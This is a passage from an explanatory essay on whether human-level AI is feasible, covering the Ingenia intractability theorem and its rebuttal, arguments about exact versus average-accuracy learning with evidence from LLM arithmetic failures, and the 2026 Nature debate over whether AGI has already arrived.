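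The proof therefore requires a learner that works on every distribution that a fast program can generate. The appendix to the original paper defines the learner this way, as Guerzhoy points out. The theorem holds under that definition, but the problem is misnamed, because it is the general problem of learning any function from examples. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some functions are too hard to learn.

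Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would apply to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. If we replace "situation" with "photograph" and "human-like behaviour" with "correct label", every line of the proof still works, because none uses any fact about people. Van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge that Perfect-vs-Chance has "no special connection to human cognition". With those replacements, the proof would show that no feasible method can learn to label ImageNet photographs even slightly better than chance. In the standard version of the test, which has 1,000 categories, a random guess is right one time in 1,000. But in 2012, a neural network trained by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues was right more than 60 percent of the time.

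The theorem requires performance only slightly above chance, and these networks exceed that threshold by a factor of hundreds. They meet it even if, as a defender might answer, they do not see as people do, a difference on which van Rooij and colleagues cite research. Setting the threshold so low made the argument strong, but it also made the argument easy to refute with a working system.

### Hard problems with easy special cases

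Guerzhoy's objection depends on the fact that an NP-hard problem may still be easy to solve in large and useful families of cases. If a problem is NP-hard, no fast method solves every case, assuming, as most experts do, that some problems in NP have no fast solution.

Satisfiability is the best-known problem of this kind. For example, a host might need a guest list that meets a set of conditions, such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Cara". The list has to satisfy at least one part of each condition. When conditions can have three parts, the problem is NP-hard.

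The host can quickly solve 2-SAT, the version of the problem in which no condition has more than two parts. Suppose the host tentatively invites Ann. The condition "leave out Ann, or invite Dan" now requires inviting Dan, which may require other decisions. If these lead to a contradiction, the host undoes them and leaves Ann out instead. If that also leads to a contradiction, no guest list works. If the decisions don't conflict, the host can keep them and move on to the next undecided guest. This method doesn't work when conditions have three parts. Inviting Ann may then leave the host with "invite Dan, or invite Eve", which doesn't determine which of them to invite, so the possibilities multiply.

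Every 2-SAT problem is also a satisfiability problem. The proof that satisfiability is hard nevertheless gives no reason to think that 2-SAT is.

Learning problems can differ just as much. Suppose each example is a small picture of black and white dots, labeled 0 or 1. In one data set, the label is 1 whenever more than half the dots are white. A simple learning algorithm can learn this rule from a modest number of pictures.

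In another data set, a computer adds a secret key to each picture, runs the result through a cryptographic hash function and uses the first bit of the output as the label. Changing a single pixel changes about half the bits of the output, and nobody without the key can predict which ones. The labeling program is short and fast, and anyone with the key can label every picture correctly, but the labels look random to everyone else. If the hash function works as intended, no feasible number of examples will help a learner predict the next label.

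Both data sets belong to the perfect case of Perfect-vs-Chance, since a short, fast program gets every label right. A learner that worked on every distribution would have to break the hash function as well as notice the white dots. People can't break the hash function either, so failing to break it doesn't make a machine less intelligent than a person.

### What a repaired proof would have to show

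The rebuttal does not settle whether human behaviour resembles the white dots or the hash function. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that AGI is learnable, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable. A valid proof of intractability would have to show that human behaviour in particular is hard to learn, and Guerzhoy describes three obstacles to such a proof.

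The first problem is that nobody has a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. For the reduction to work, every case of a known hard problem would have to translate into a set of situations together with what people do in them. A mathematician can't prove anything about such a translation without an exact description of what people do. The original paper uses the set B_s in place of this description but never specifies what belongs to it.

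Evidence suggests that human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Apart from a few mistakes, records of chess games contain only legal moves, and this alone rules out nearly all conceivable distributions of moves. Natural images also have a layered structure, in which edges form shapes and shapes form objects. Such regularities make a distribution easier to learn.

The next difficulty for the argument is inductive bias, the preferences built into a learner. A learner with suitable preferences may succeed quickly even where a search through all possible programs is hopeless. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image, so a network that learns to recognise an ear in one corner can recognise it anywhere. This suits photographs, and such networks are comparatively easy to train on them. The no-free-lunch theorem makes precise the idea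 that no learner's preferences suit every problem, but an engineer building an AGI needs preferences that suit only one. Guerzhoy concedes that nobody knows whether engineers will ever find such preferences, but a proof of intractability would have to show that they can't.

The proof by van Rooij and colleagues allows any learning method, and so any inductive bias, as they could point out in reply. But it tests the method on every distribution, which cancels the benefit of a bias suited to human behaviour.

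The remaining obstacle concerns attempts to base the proof on human behaviour that is hard to learn. People can follow algorithms, including ones whose results are very difficult to predict from examples. A patient person could work out a cryptographic hash by hand, for instance. If the training data included many such calculations, a learner would seem to face the hash problem after all.

Guerzhoy doubts that this rescues the theorem. People have little working memory, so they do long calculations on paper. Learning may become much easier if the data include these written steps, and may become impossible for uninteresting reasons if they don't. For instance, a one-time pad encrypts a message by combining it with a secret random key of the same length. No learner could predict a person's encrypted messages from data that omit the key, and nobody would take this failure as a sign of low intelligence.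 Most algorithms that people carry out also exist as published computer code, which a learner could find in its training data. A repaired proof would therefore have to identify a part of human behaviour that is both unlearnable and important for intelligence, and nobody has yet done so.

### How van Rooij and colleagues defend their conclusion

The best available defence of the argument is that human thought is general. Van Rooij and colleagues describe human-level intelligence as the ability to bring any belief to bear on any new problem. A person who plays chess can also work out why the opponent left the room angrily, and years later use the episode in a novel. If people can respond to anything, perhaps the distribution of their behaviour is effectively arbitrary.

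This confuses the range of problems that people attempt with the range that they solve. People can try to predict the next label in the hashed data set, but they will do no better than guessing, so a program that guesses behaves as a person would. The variety of human situations does make learning harder, perhaps very hard, but variety alone does not hide patterns as well as a hash function does.

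Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that their theorem underestimates the difficulty of the real task, because in their simplified version Dr. Ingenia has perfect data and has to meet only a low standard. That would be true if all their changes made the task easier. But requiring success on every distribution makes it harder, and no amount of clean data compensates for that. The theorem therefore does not establish how hard it is to succeed on one particular distribution.

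Van Rooij and colleagues also address the fact that AI systems keep improving. They reason that because developers built these systems in a limited time, the systems can't have solved an intractable problem, so they must be failing even if they look impressive. They predict that careful tests will expose the difference, and say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. The paper cites several cases in which stricter tests did expose weaknesses. But as a defence of the theorem, this reasoning is circular, because it assumes that the theorem applies to human behaviour.

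They add that however much AI improves, it will be "wrong in exponentially many situations". This is less damaging than it sounds, because it can be true of a system that is rarely wrong. There are about 10^30 possible situations that can be described in 100 bits, so a program that handled 99.9 percent of them correctly would still be wrong in about 10^27. Most uses of a system depend on how often it is wrong in the situations it actually meets.

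The theorem also doesn't show when learning becomes impractical. Intractability concerns how the required computing resources grow as n increases without limit. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that learning may be practical for trivially simple situations and say that it requires astronomical resources at human levels of complexity. But the proof doesn't estimate n for human life or the resources needed at any given n. Even if the proof did apply to human behaviour, one would need both estimates to conclude that AGI is out of reach for decades.

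Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that engineers can't avoid the problem by building good models of separate abilities, such as vision and language, and combining them into a complete mind. If engineers could build and join the parts quickly, they would have a fast way of building the whole, which van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved impossible. The inference is valid, but it depends on the flawed theorem and so gives no separate reason to believe the conclusion.

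Their objection to the claim that AGI is inevitable is stronger. They argue that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed needs a procedure that provably finds its object in a realistic time. No developer has such a proof for AGI, and the theorem shows that no feasible learning method is guaranteed to work for all possible data. But engineers often succeed without such a proof, as they did when they trained neural networks to recognise photographs.

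Van Rooij and Guest (2026) still cite the theorem as an established result in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, which warns psychologists against using AI systems in place of human participants. They write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. The article does not answer Guerzhoy's objection. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, a Radboud University news item about the article, van Rooij says technology companies "won't even be able to get close", whatever resources they spend on training.

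In a footnote to a preprint of the article, van Rooij and Guest concede that AI systems may predict or imitate human performance on well-defined tasks, and deny only that they can do so across all domains. If AI systems can do this for some tasks, then some human behaviour is regular enough to learn. Researchers can find out how far that regularity extends only by studying particular abilities and particular learners.

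### The argument from evolution

A physical process has already produced billions of minds. In the 2026 taxonomy, Guerzhoy uses this fact against anyone who believes both that the mind is physical and that no physical process can produce human-level language in a feasible amount of time, since evolution appears to have done so.

Guerzhoy sees two options for people who hold both beliefs. One is to accept that P = NP, which would mean that a computer can quickly solve any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Producing minds would then be feasible. Most computer scientists reject P = NP, and the Ingenia theorem depends on it being false.

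Alternatively, they could say that human minds evolved even though this was exponentially unlikely. A selection effect might explain why it does not look so unlikely to us. In a large enough universe, even an extremely improbable event may happen somewhere, and only the places where minds arose have anyone to wonder about it. This position is consistent, but it treats the whole history of human intelligence as a fluke. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P and NP differ, as a minority of experts already do.

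It is simpler to give up the belief that producing minds is intractable than to revise computer science to explain how evolution produced them. Minds can be feasible to produce even if P and NP differ, just as 2-SAT is easy even if satisfiability is hard in general.

A defender of the Ingenia theorem could reply that evolution did not solve AI-by-Learning, which is a better reply than either of Guerzhoy's two. Evolution had no examples of human behaviour to copy, and it did not have to produce humans in particular, since any other intelligent species would have served as well. Imitating a specific kind of mind from records of its behaviour could be harder than producing some mind or other. This reply defends the theorem, but not the broader statement by van Rooij and colleagues that there is no way to "proceduralise or automate" the creation of minds. It also makes the theorem less relevant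 to AGI, because a machine could do most kinds of intellectual work without behaving like a person.

The defender can also point to the scale of evolution, which took roughly four billion years and involved every organism that ever lived. A process can be mathematically tractable and still require far more resources than any company or government has. However, the theorem gives no estimate of the resources needed. Engineers also have a starting point that evolution lacked, because they can train their systems on what people have already written.

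## The argument that average accuracy is not enough for reasoning

Van Rooij and colleagues argued that no feasible method can learn human behaviour even slightly better than chance. György and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, raise a different objection, which applies to systems that are right nearly all the time. They hold that general intelligence needs sound deduction, the ability to derive new facts from given facts and rules without error. A tax calculation, for example, comes out wrong if any step is wrong. They argue that statistical learning is not designed to achieve soundness, because its goal is only to make few errors on average.

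György and colleagues think learned systems can reason exactly if researchers make exact learning the goal, and they do not conclude that AGI is impossible. They do not discuss the nature of minds, unlike the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that minds reason systematically and that neural networks cannot.

### Average error and worst-case error

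Let ℓ(x, y, θ) be the loss of a model with parameters θ when the input is x and the correct answer is y. Statistical learning looks for parameters that make the expected loss small:

L(θ) = average of ℓ(x, y, θ) over pairs (x, y) drawn from a distribution

Exact learning looks at the input on which the model does worst:

L*(θ) = largest value, over all valid inputs x, of the average of ℓ(x, y, θ) over the correct answers y

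The second formula still contains an average because a question can have several correct answers. When each question has only one, and the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, L is the error rate. L* is then 0 if the model is always right and 1 if it is ever wrong.

Suppose a model gets ten inputs wrong out of the 1,048,576 possible strings of 20 bits. If all inputs are equally likely, its error rate is about one in 100,000, and a test on 10,000 random inputs has a 91 percent chance of finding no mistake. But L* is 1 both for this model and for one that gets every input wrong, so they fail the exact standard equally.

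L* also equals the model's expected loss under the worst possible distribution of inputs. Expected loss is an average over inputs, so it can't exceed L*, the loss on the worst input, and it equals L* when the distribution supplies only that input. In the example, a user who asked only about the ten bad strings would see only errors. A model therefore meets the exact standard only if it withstands every distribution shift. György and colleagues argue that developers of general-purpose systems already want this, because they don't know what users will ask. When a model does badly on a new benchmark, developers add training data and train it again.

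Researchers often say that a model has learned a "statistical shortcut" when it relies on a pattern that works on the training distribution but not in general. György and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a model has learned a shortcut if its worst-case loss is no better than random guessing. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input meets this definition if it gets even one input wrong. The term therefore covers both a model that ignores the correct rule and one that almost always follows it, although the second may be far more useful.

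### How many examples exact learning needs

György and colleagues prove that the two standards can require very different amounts of data, even for linear classifiers, the simple models that failed on the lamp. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, roughly d² random examples are enough to bring the average error below 1/d for inputs of d bits. For 100 bits, this means on the order of 10,000 examples. The guarantee holds for any distribution of inputs, as long as some linear classifier labels every example correctly.

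Suppose the true rule is either "always no" or "yes only if every bit is 0". A linear classifier can express both. If the inputs are uniformly random, the two rules produce identical examples until the all-zero string appears. With 20 bits, a learner that has seen 500,000 examples still has a 62 percent chance of having missed it. With 100 bits, the learner would need about 10^30 examples, on average, to see it once.

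A general theorem shows that if two rules disagree on a random input with probability p, any learner given fewer than 1/(2p) examples has at least a one-in-four chance of failing to identify one of the rules when it is the correct one. With so few examples, the chance that the two rules agree on all of them is more than one half. In that case both rules produce the same data, so the learner gives the same answer for both and is wrong about one. Its probabilities of failure under the two rules therefore add up to at least one half, so the larger is at least one quarter.

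This can happen even when yes and no answers are about equally common. Suppose the input is two numbers, and the rule is either "the first is at least as large as the second" or "the first is larger". These rules differ only for ties. For 10-bit numbers, a tie occurs once in 1,024 random pairs, so the theorem applies with fewer than 512 examples. For 50-bit numbers, it applies with fewer than about 560 trillion.

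The theorem also applies to people. Someone who sees only pairs of unequal numbers can't tell which of the two rules produced the labels. The difficulty comes from a lack of evidence, not from a weakness specific to neural networks.

A learner could still get "at least as large" right without evidence if it happened to be biased toward that rule. György and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, about learners without such a bias. They call a learner symmetric if a certain change to its data, such as swapping the labels yes and no, changes what it learns in the same way. A transformer trained from scratch on yes-or-no questions has this label symmetry, and it also treats the symbols 0 and 1 alike at the start. Swapping the 0s and 1s in two numbers reverses their order, which turns "at least as large" into "at most as large". Swapping yes and no then turns this into "larger". The two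 rules are therefore equally hard for such a learner, so with too few examples it fails on each of them with probability at least a quarter.

The second theorem assumes random examples from a distribution with the same symmetries, such as the uniform one. It has little bearing on a language model that has already trained on much text about numbers, because such a model no longer treats 0 and 1 alike. A single example with two equal numbers would also distinguish the rules, and a user can state what to do about ties. The theorems are a strong argument against relying on random examples to teach an exact rule, but developers can teach one in other ways.

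Ordinary training can destroy a rule a network already has. György and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Guy Van den Broeck, who set a transformer's weights so that it solved a type of logic problem exactly. Training it further to predict the next word on such problems destroyed the exact solution. The usual loss can favour a boundary far from the training examples on both sides, even when the true rule's boundary lies elsewhere.

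### Arithmetic, word problems and planning

The failures that György and colleagues list date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4 solved 0.6 percent of a set of travel-planning problems. Leading models made mistakes in counting, simple ciphers, and word problems that required only basic arithmetic and an understanding of family relations. György and colleagues concede that newer models often fix the reported failures, but point out that people kept finding new ones of the same kind.

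By 2026, leading models scored about 98 to 99.7 percent on the GSM8K test set of 1,319 school word problems, each taking two to eight steps, according to CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark results. A model with the top score still gets about four problems wrong. The travel-planning figure is for a model released in 2023 and does not show how well current systems perform.

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked leading models of 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Every model without a tool for running code became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made errors noticeably often at 20 digits. Many mistakes came from lining up the two numbers' digits in the wrong columns. Others came from carrying a 1 when a column added up to 9, or failing to carry when it added up to 10.

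Multiplication is harder still. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) scored each problem's difficulty by multiplying its total number of digits by its number of non-zero digits. Two five-digit numbers without zeros score 100, and accuracy often fell close to zero above that score. The models read the numbers almost perfectly, so the problem was the calculation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found higher accuracy for leading models, which stayed above 50 percent up to eight digits, but every model failed at 15 digits.

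Newer models do better. In an informal check updated in June 2026, *LLM Mental Math* reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 answered each of seven multiplication problems correctly five times. The hardest problem had two nine-digit numbers and scored 324 on Balter and colleagues' difficulty scale. No model had a perfect score a year earlier. But seven problems are too few to rule out rare errors, which matter under the exact standard.

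*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) proposes a practical measure of the exact standard, the "zero-error horizon", which is the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. When asked for only the answer, without tools, GPT-5.2 correctly multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126, but gave 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82. It also misjudged whether the string 11000 contains an odd or even number of ones.

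Models with the same average accuracy can have different horizons. Two open models from the Qwen2.5 family both scored 98.6 percent on products of numbers up to 99, but one had a horizon of 33 and the other 42. But the measure is unstable, because a single error on a small problem can turn an otherwise excellent score into a poor one.

A model's wrong answers are often good approximations. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) studied several small open models and found that when one of them multiplied incorrectly, its answers were off by only 1.1 percent on average. An error of that size is acceptable in an estimate of a crowd's size but not in a bank balance.

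### Teaching the steps of a procedure

As remedies, György and colleagues propose tests that actively search for failures, networks whose built-in structure suits the task, and training examples that developers choose to be instructive. They prove that one standard learning method can learn any linear classifier on d bits exactly from a suitable set of at most 2d + 2 examples. For 20 bits, that is at most 42 examples out of about a million possible inputs. However, the set depends on both the classifier and the learning method, and an ordinary neural network would probably learn little from so few examples.

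Another remedy is to teach the steps as well as the answers. Zhang and colleagues had shown that networks trained on one distribution of logic problems could fall to chance accuracy on another. György and colleagues used the same kind of problems, but trained a transformer to write out each newly derived fact before answering. Tested on about 2,000 problems from each distribution, it correctly answered all of those from the training distribution and 99.9 percent of those from the other, which is a large improvement but still not exact learning.

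A harder test in arithmetic is length generalization, which means success on inputs longer than any in the training data. Standard training does badly even without the extra length. UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes experiments in which models with two to twelve layers stayed below 1 percent accuracy on four-digit multiplication because they failed to keep earlier results for later use. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) reports that transformers with special number formats and written working can handle numbers two to seven times as long as those in training, but that accuracy drops quickly beyond that.

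*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves that a network can, with high probability, learn to add any two 10-bit numbers exactly from 40 examples, although there are more than a million such pairs. Each example teaches one small operation, such as adding two bits or passing on a carry. The network applies these operations repeatedly, and rounding after each step removes small errors before they build up. The proof is idealised because it concerns the average of many infinitely wide networks. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to tasks such as finding shortest routes, with limits on memory and on the number of connections at each point.

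Papazov and colleagues trained small networks to do arithmetic on a grid, much as a child does sums on squared paper. At each step, the network reads one square, writes a symbol in it and moves to a neighbouring square. The training data show every move in a worked example. After training on 25 worked additions of binary numbers of up to three digits, some networks could add 5,000-digit numbers, the longest tested. Networks for decimal addition needed 250 examples. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers that are all nines takes 50,070,010 moves, and the successful decimal networks got every move right.

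No test of this kind can prove that a network is exact. Papazov and colleagues show that no general method can determine how long the test inputs would have to be. They therefore converted trained networks into explicit tables of rules and used proofs written by GPT-6 Astra to establish that the tables are correct for numbers of any length. Extending the proofs to the networks themselves requires extra assumptions, which experiments support.

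These results support György and colleagues' belief that exact learning is possible. Papazov and colleagues used gradient descent to reduce an ordinary average loss, so exact learning does not require a new objective. They also constructed faulty rules that fit all the training examples but stop too early on longer numbers. Most of the larger networks they trained could have expressed these rules but learned ones that kept working on longer numbers. The training data could not exclude the faulty rules, so the learner's inductive bias must have done so. Nobody yet knows how reliable that bias is.

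The main limitation is that producing the worked examples required somebody to write the correct procedure first. Schoolbook addition has such a procedure, but much intellectual work consists of finding one.

### Accurate networks that no algorithm can find

In 2022 the mathematicians Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen described a more fundamental obstacle in *PNAS*. They studied problems such as reconstructing an image from incomplete measurements, and proved that for some of these an accurate neural network exists but no algorithm can reliably compute it, however much data and time the algorithm has.

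The obstacle arises because computers read measured quantities only to a finite number of digits. Suppose a program must name the cheaper of two shops and can read each price to any number of decimal places, but never to the end. If the prices are equal, either answer is acceptable, but the program must stop reading at some point and name a shop, say the first. It would give the same answer if the first shop's price were slightly higher in a decimal place it had not read, and that answer would be wrong, however tiny the difference. Similarly, a minute change in the data can completely change which network is the right one.

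The theorem limits precision but does not rule out useful results. For any whole number K above 2, there are problems for which no algorithm can reach K correct digits with a probability above one half. For the same problems, an algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but only with unlimited data. It can reach K − 2 digits, or eight digits when K is 10, with a limited number of examples.

Related theorems also have narrow conditions. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves that for many simple classification problems, training a network of fixed design produces a network that is either inaccurate or unstable, meaning that tiny changes to the input can alter its answer. Networks that are both accurate and stable do exist for these problems. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that no algorithm can perfectly minimise the loss of a certain small network, but the result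 concerns the weights, and different weights can give nearly the same outputs. In image reconstruction, *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) cites later work by Antun, Colbrook and Hansen in which an algorithm finds accurate, stable networks, provided the images have suitable structure.

These results matter for scientific computing, but they give little reason to doubt that AGI can be built. Whole numbers and written sentences have finite, exact representations, so they do not have the problem of unread digits. When the problem does occur, it also affects people and their instruments.

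### People make mistakes too

Few people could work out the 15,876 products within GPT-5.2's horizon in their heads without a mistake. If AGI only has to reach about human level, it can't require perfect deduction.

György and colleagues answer this sort of objection on practical grounds. They accept that current methods may gradually remove the embarrassing mistakes, but argue that even unlikely errors become unacceptable once a system has enough power to cause a catastrophe. Exactness would also spare designers from deciding which failures to tolerate. These are good reasons to want exact reasoning, especially in a system that controls something dangerous, but they don't show that general intelligence depends on it, as the paper's title claims it does.

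A better argument is that some of the models' mistakes look different in kind from a person's. Someone who has learned long addition may slip, but they can use the same procedure for numbers of any length and go back to check a column. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 added more accurately when the number of digits was a multiple of three, because its input system splits digits into groups of three, which has nothing to do with addition. But the carrying errors were largely independent of one another, much like lapses of attention. The evidence therefore doesn't support a simple contrast between people who know the rule and machines that only imitate it.

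Test conditions also matter. People normally work out 127 × 82 on paper, and might also be wrong by 100 if they had to answer immediately. But hardly anyone who can count would get the number of ones in 11000 wrong. According to Sato, even GPT-5.2's reasoning mode often misjudged whether a short string of brackets was balanced. A model can therefore fail at a task that is trivial for people while outperforming them at a harder one.

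### Handing exact work to a program

A language model can use a calculator for long sums, as people usually do. In Bie and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, usually by writing a short program to add the numbers. It still made some errors because it didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly. Sato notes that a system with a calculator could in principle have an unlimited zero-error horizon for multiplication, but may do small calculations without it and get one wrong.

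Developers can reduce these errors with ordinary code, for example by sending every sum to the calculator and inserting the result automatically. The learned network then only has to recognise that the task calls for a calculator and pass on the right numbers. This is a strong reply to anyone who infers from failures at long multiplication that current methods can't produce a system that calculates reliably.

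György and colleagues anticipate this reply. They agree that when a problem already comes in symbols, as in chess or formal mathematics, an exact program can guarantee a correct answer, and mistakes by the learned part only slow down the search. But most problems come in ordinary language, and a learned system has to translate them first. If the translation is wrong, the exact program gives a correct answer to the wrong problem. They cite a 2025 system that correctly translated mathematical problems into formal language 76 percent of the time on familiar kinds of problem and 46 percent on unfamiliar ones.

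The objection is right that delegation doesn't make the whole system exact, but translating a problem into a program can be much easier than calculating the answer. Copying two 100-digit numbers into a program requires no carrying, and the program needs only one line however long the numbers are. A program can do all the sums on a tax return, but the system still has to decide whether a spare bedroom with a desk counts as an office. Calculation can't settle that question, and tax advisers can disagree about it too.

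## The dispute over whether human-level AI has already arrived

Some researchers think current methods have already produced AGI, even though these systems still make mistakes. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February commentary in *Nature*. The four work at the University of California San Diego, in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. If they are right, any proof that today's methods can't reach AGI must contain an error.

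### The standard that people meet

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Since no individual can do them all, they require sufficient breadth, meaning ability in many domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and sufficient depth, meaning strong performance within each domain. They set no exact threshold and use clear cases as a guide, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it however well they calculate.

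According to a University of California article by Erika Johnson, Chen and colleagues say that general intelligence does not require perfection, since experts make mistakes even in their own fields. They say a system also does not have to master every task, work the way a human brain does, or surpass human ability.

They also want machines to be judged by the same kind of evidence as people. People judge whether someone understands something from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside that person's head, and become more confident as the evidence accumulates.

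Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries. They conclude that leading models have reached the expert level and that few people would reach the superhuman level.

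For the Turing-test level, Johnson cites a 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Each judge was choosing between the model and a real person, so the real people, who all had general intelligence, lost almost three times out of four. The judges must have been responding to something other than general intelligence, such as conversational style. GPT-4.5 also did only about half as well without instructions to play a particular kind of person. The expert-level results are more persuasive because a solution to an olympiad problem is right or wrong regardless of its style.

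### Objections that might also rule out people

Chen and colleagues answer several objections by pointing out that people would fail the same test. The philosophy news site Daily Nous quotes some of these answers in its post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, and philosophers dispute them in the comments.

One objection is that language models hallucinate. Chen and colleagues reply that people also have false memories and often assert them confidently. One commenter answers that a philosophy professor can usually say which topics they are weak on, while a model's errors are unpredictable. This is a stronger objection than simply saying that models make errors, and researchers can test it by comparing a model's stated confidence with how often it is right.

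Another objection is that models have no body. Chen and colleagues respond with the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Will Conner, a commenter, replies that Hawking had a body, and that bodies matter because they let an intelligent being respond to feedback from its environment. But a model that runs a program, reads the error message and fixes the fault is also responding to feedback. Daniel Story argues that Chen and colleagues are inconsistent because they first define general intelligence by what humans can do, then call the demand for motor skills a bias toward humans. He is right, but the inconsistency doesn't affect a claim about intellectual work alone.

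Models also need far more data than children do. Chen and colleagues answer that someone who takes ten years to become a chess master plays as well as someone who takes one. But this comparison covers only skills already learned. People can also learn an unfamiliar job in a few weeks, which a system that needed millions of examples could not do. Language models can pick up some new tasks from a few examples in their input, so the relevant question is how far this ability extends.

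The most disputed answer concerns autonomy. Chen and colleagues accept that models typically act only when a user gives them a task, but compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked. Conner thinks general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations. A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the philosophy site Leiter Reports, argues that if a person must choose every task, the general intelligence belongs to that person.

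How much this matters depends on the size of the tasks. Someone who asks an oracle a thousand small questions and combines the answers is doing much of the thinking, unlike someone who asks for a working program and receives one. The second person still sets the goal, but most employees also work toward goals that somebody else has set.

### The reply in *Nature*

The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, the human behaviour researcher Valerio Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, replied in the same journal. A preprint of their reply is titled *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*. A longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that Chen and colleagues mistake increasingly good approximations of intelligence for intelligence itself.

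They begin with the definition, saying that AGI originally meant flexible, robust competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that some later writers weakened it to high test scores or the ability to do economically useful work. By contrast, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks many people have made the term more demanding by using it for superhuman intelligence or even consciousness, according to Musser's Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. In 2023, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had argued in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that language models were already general. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was general-purpose even though it was far slower and less reliable than its successors. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence"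 to "AGI" as if the two were the same, and concludes that the answer to their question is yes in one sense and no in another.

The history of the word doesn't show whether current systems can cope with unfamiliar conditions. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) don't show this either, because developers often train models on the test questions or similar ones. They recall Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges. They also cite a 2025 study of medical AI by Gu and colleagues, in which models became unstable after minor changes but still answered accurately when key inputs were missing. A model that can give the right diagnosis without the scan must be relying on other information.

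Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at Cambridge, generalizes the objection in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026), calling it circular to use the same tests to build a system and to evaluate it. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) adds that better scores do not show that a system meets the structural requirements for general intelligence, because existing benchmarks do not cover all of those requirements.

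These are good reasons to distrust a particular score, but they don't apply to problems whose answers nobody knew. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discount AI solutions to some of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems, partly because problems can stay open when they are obscure. The Navier–Stokes problem, about the motion of fluids, is too famous for that explanation, and OpenAI announced a proposed solution to it in September 2026. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), an unreleased model generated the proof and GPT-6 Astra formalized and verified it, but the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny.

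Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that automation by AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, which they find hard to reconcile with general intelligence. But the estimate, published in 2025, is a forecast that predates the current models. Cost, regulation or slow adoption could also keep a capable system from having much economic effect.

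Quattrociocchi and colleagues' remaining argument is that the same behaviour can come from different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from those without, even in pictures they had never seen. Few would infer that pigeons can reason flexibly about people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues rely mainly on an experiment about news to show that similar behaviour in language models and humans also comes from different processes.

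### How people and models judged news sites

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo, Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2025) had six language models each classify 2,286 English-language news outlets as reliable or unreliable, based on the text of their homepages. They compared the models' classifications with those of NewsGuard, a company whose experts rate news sites against fixed criteria.

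The models' ratings matched NewsGuard's for 85 to 97 percent of the unreliable outlets. They were less accurate on the reliable ones. The two least accurate models, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o mini, rated 35 and 32 percent of these as unreliable. This error was most common for reliable outlets on the political right. Loru and colleagues suggest that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training data, so the models wrongly associate some legitimate right-leaning journalism with misinformation.

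Next, the researchers gave the models only the outlets' web addresses. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's only from 0.79 to 0.77. The models seem to have relied heavily on prior information about each outlet. People can also do this when they recognise a newspaper's name.

To compare people directly with AI agents, Loru and colleagues recruited 50 Italian speakers with no training in assessing sources. Each participant chose and ranked five of six criteria, then looked at six Italian news sites, read up to two articles on each, and said whether the site was reliable. Software agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps, and both groups assessed 27 of the same sites.

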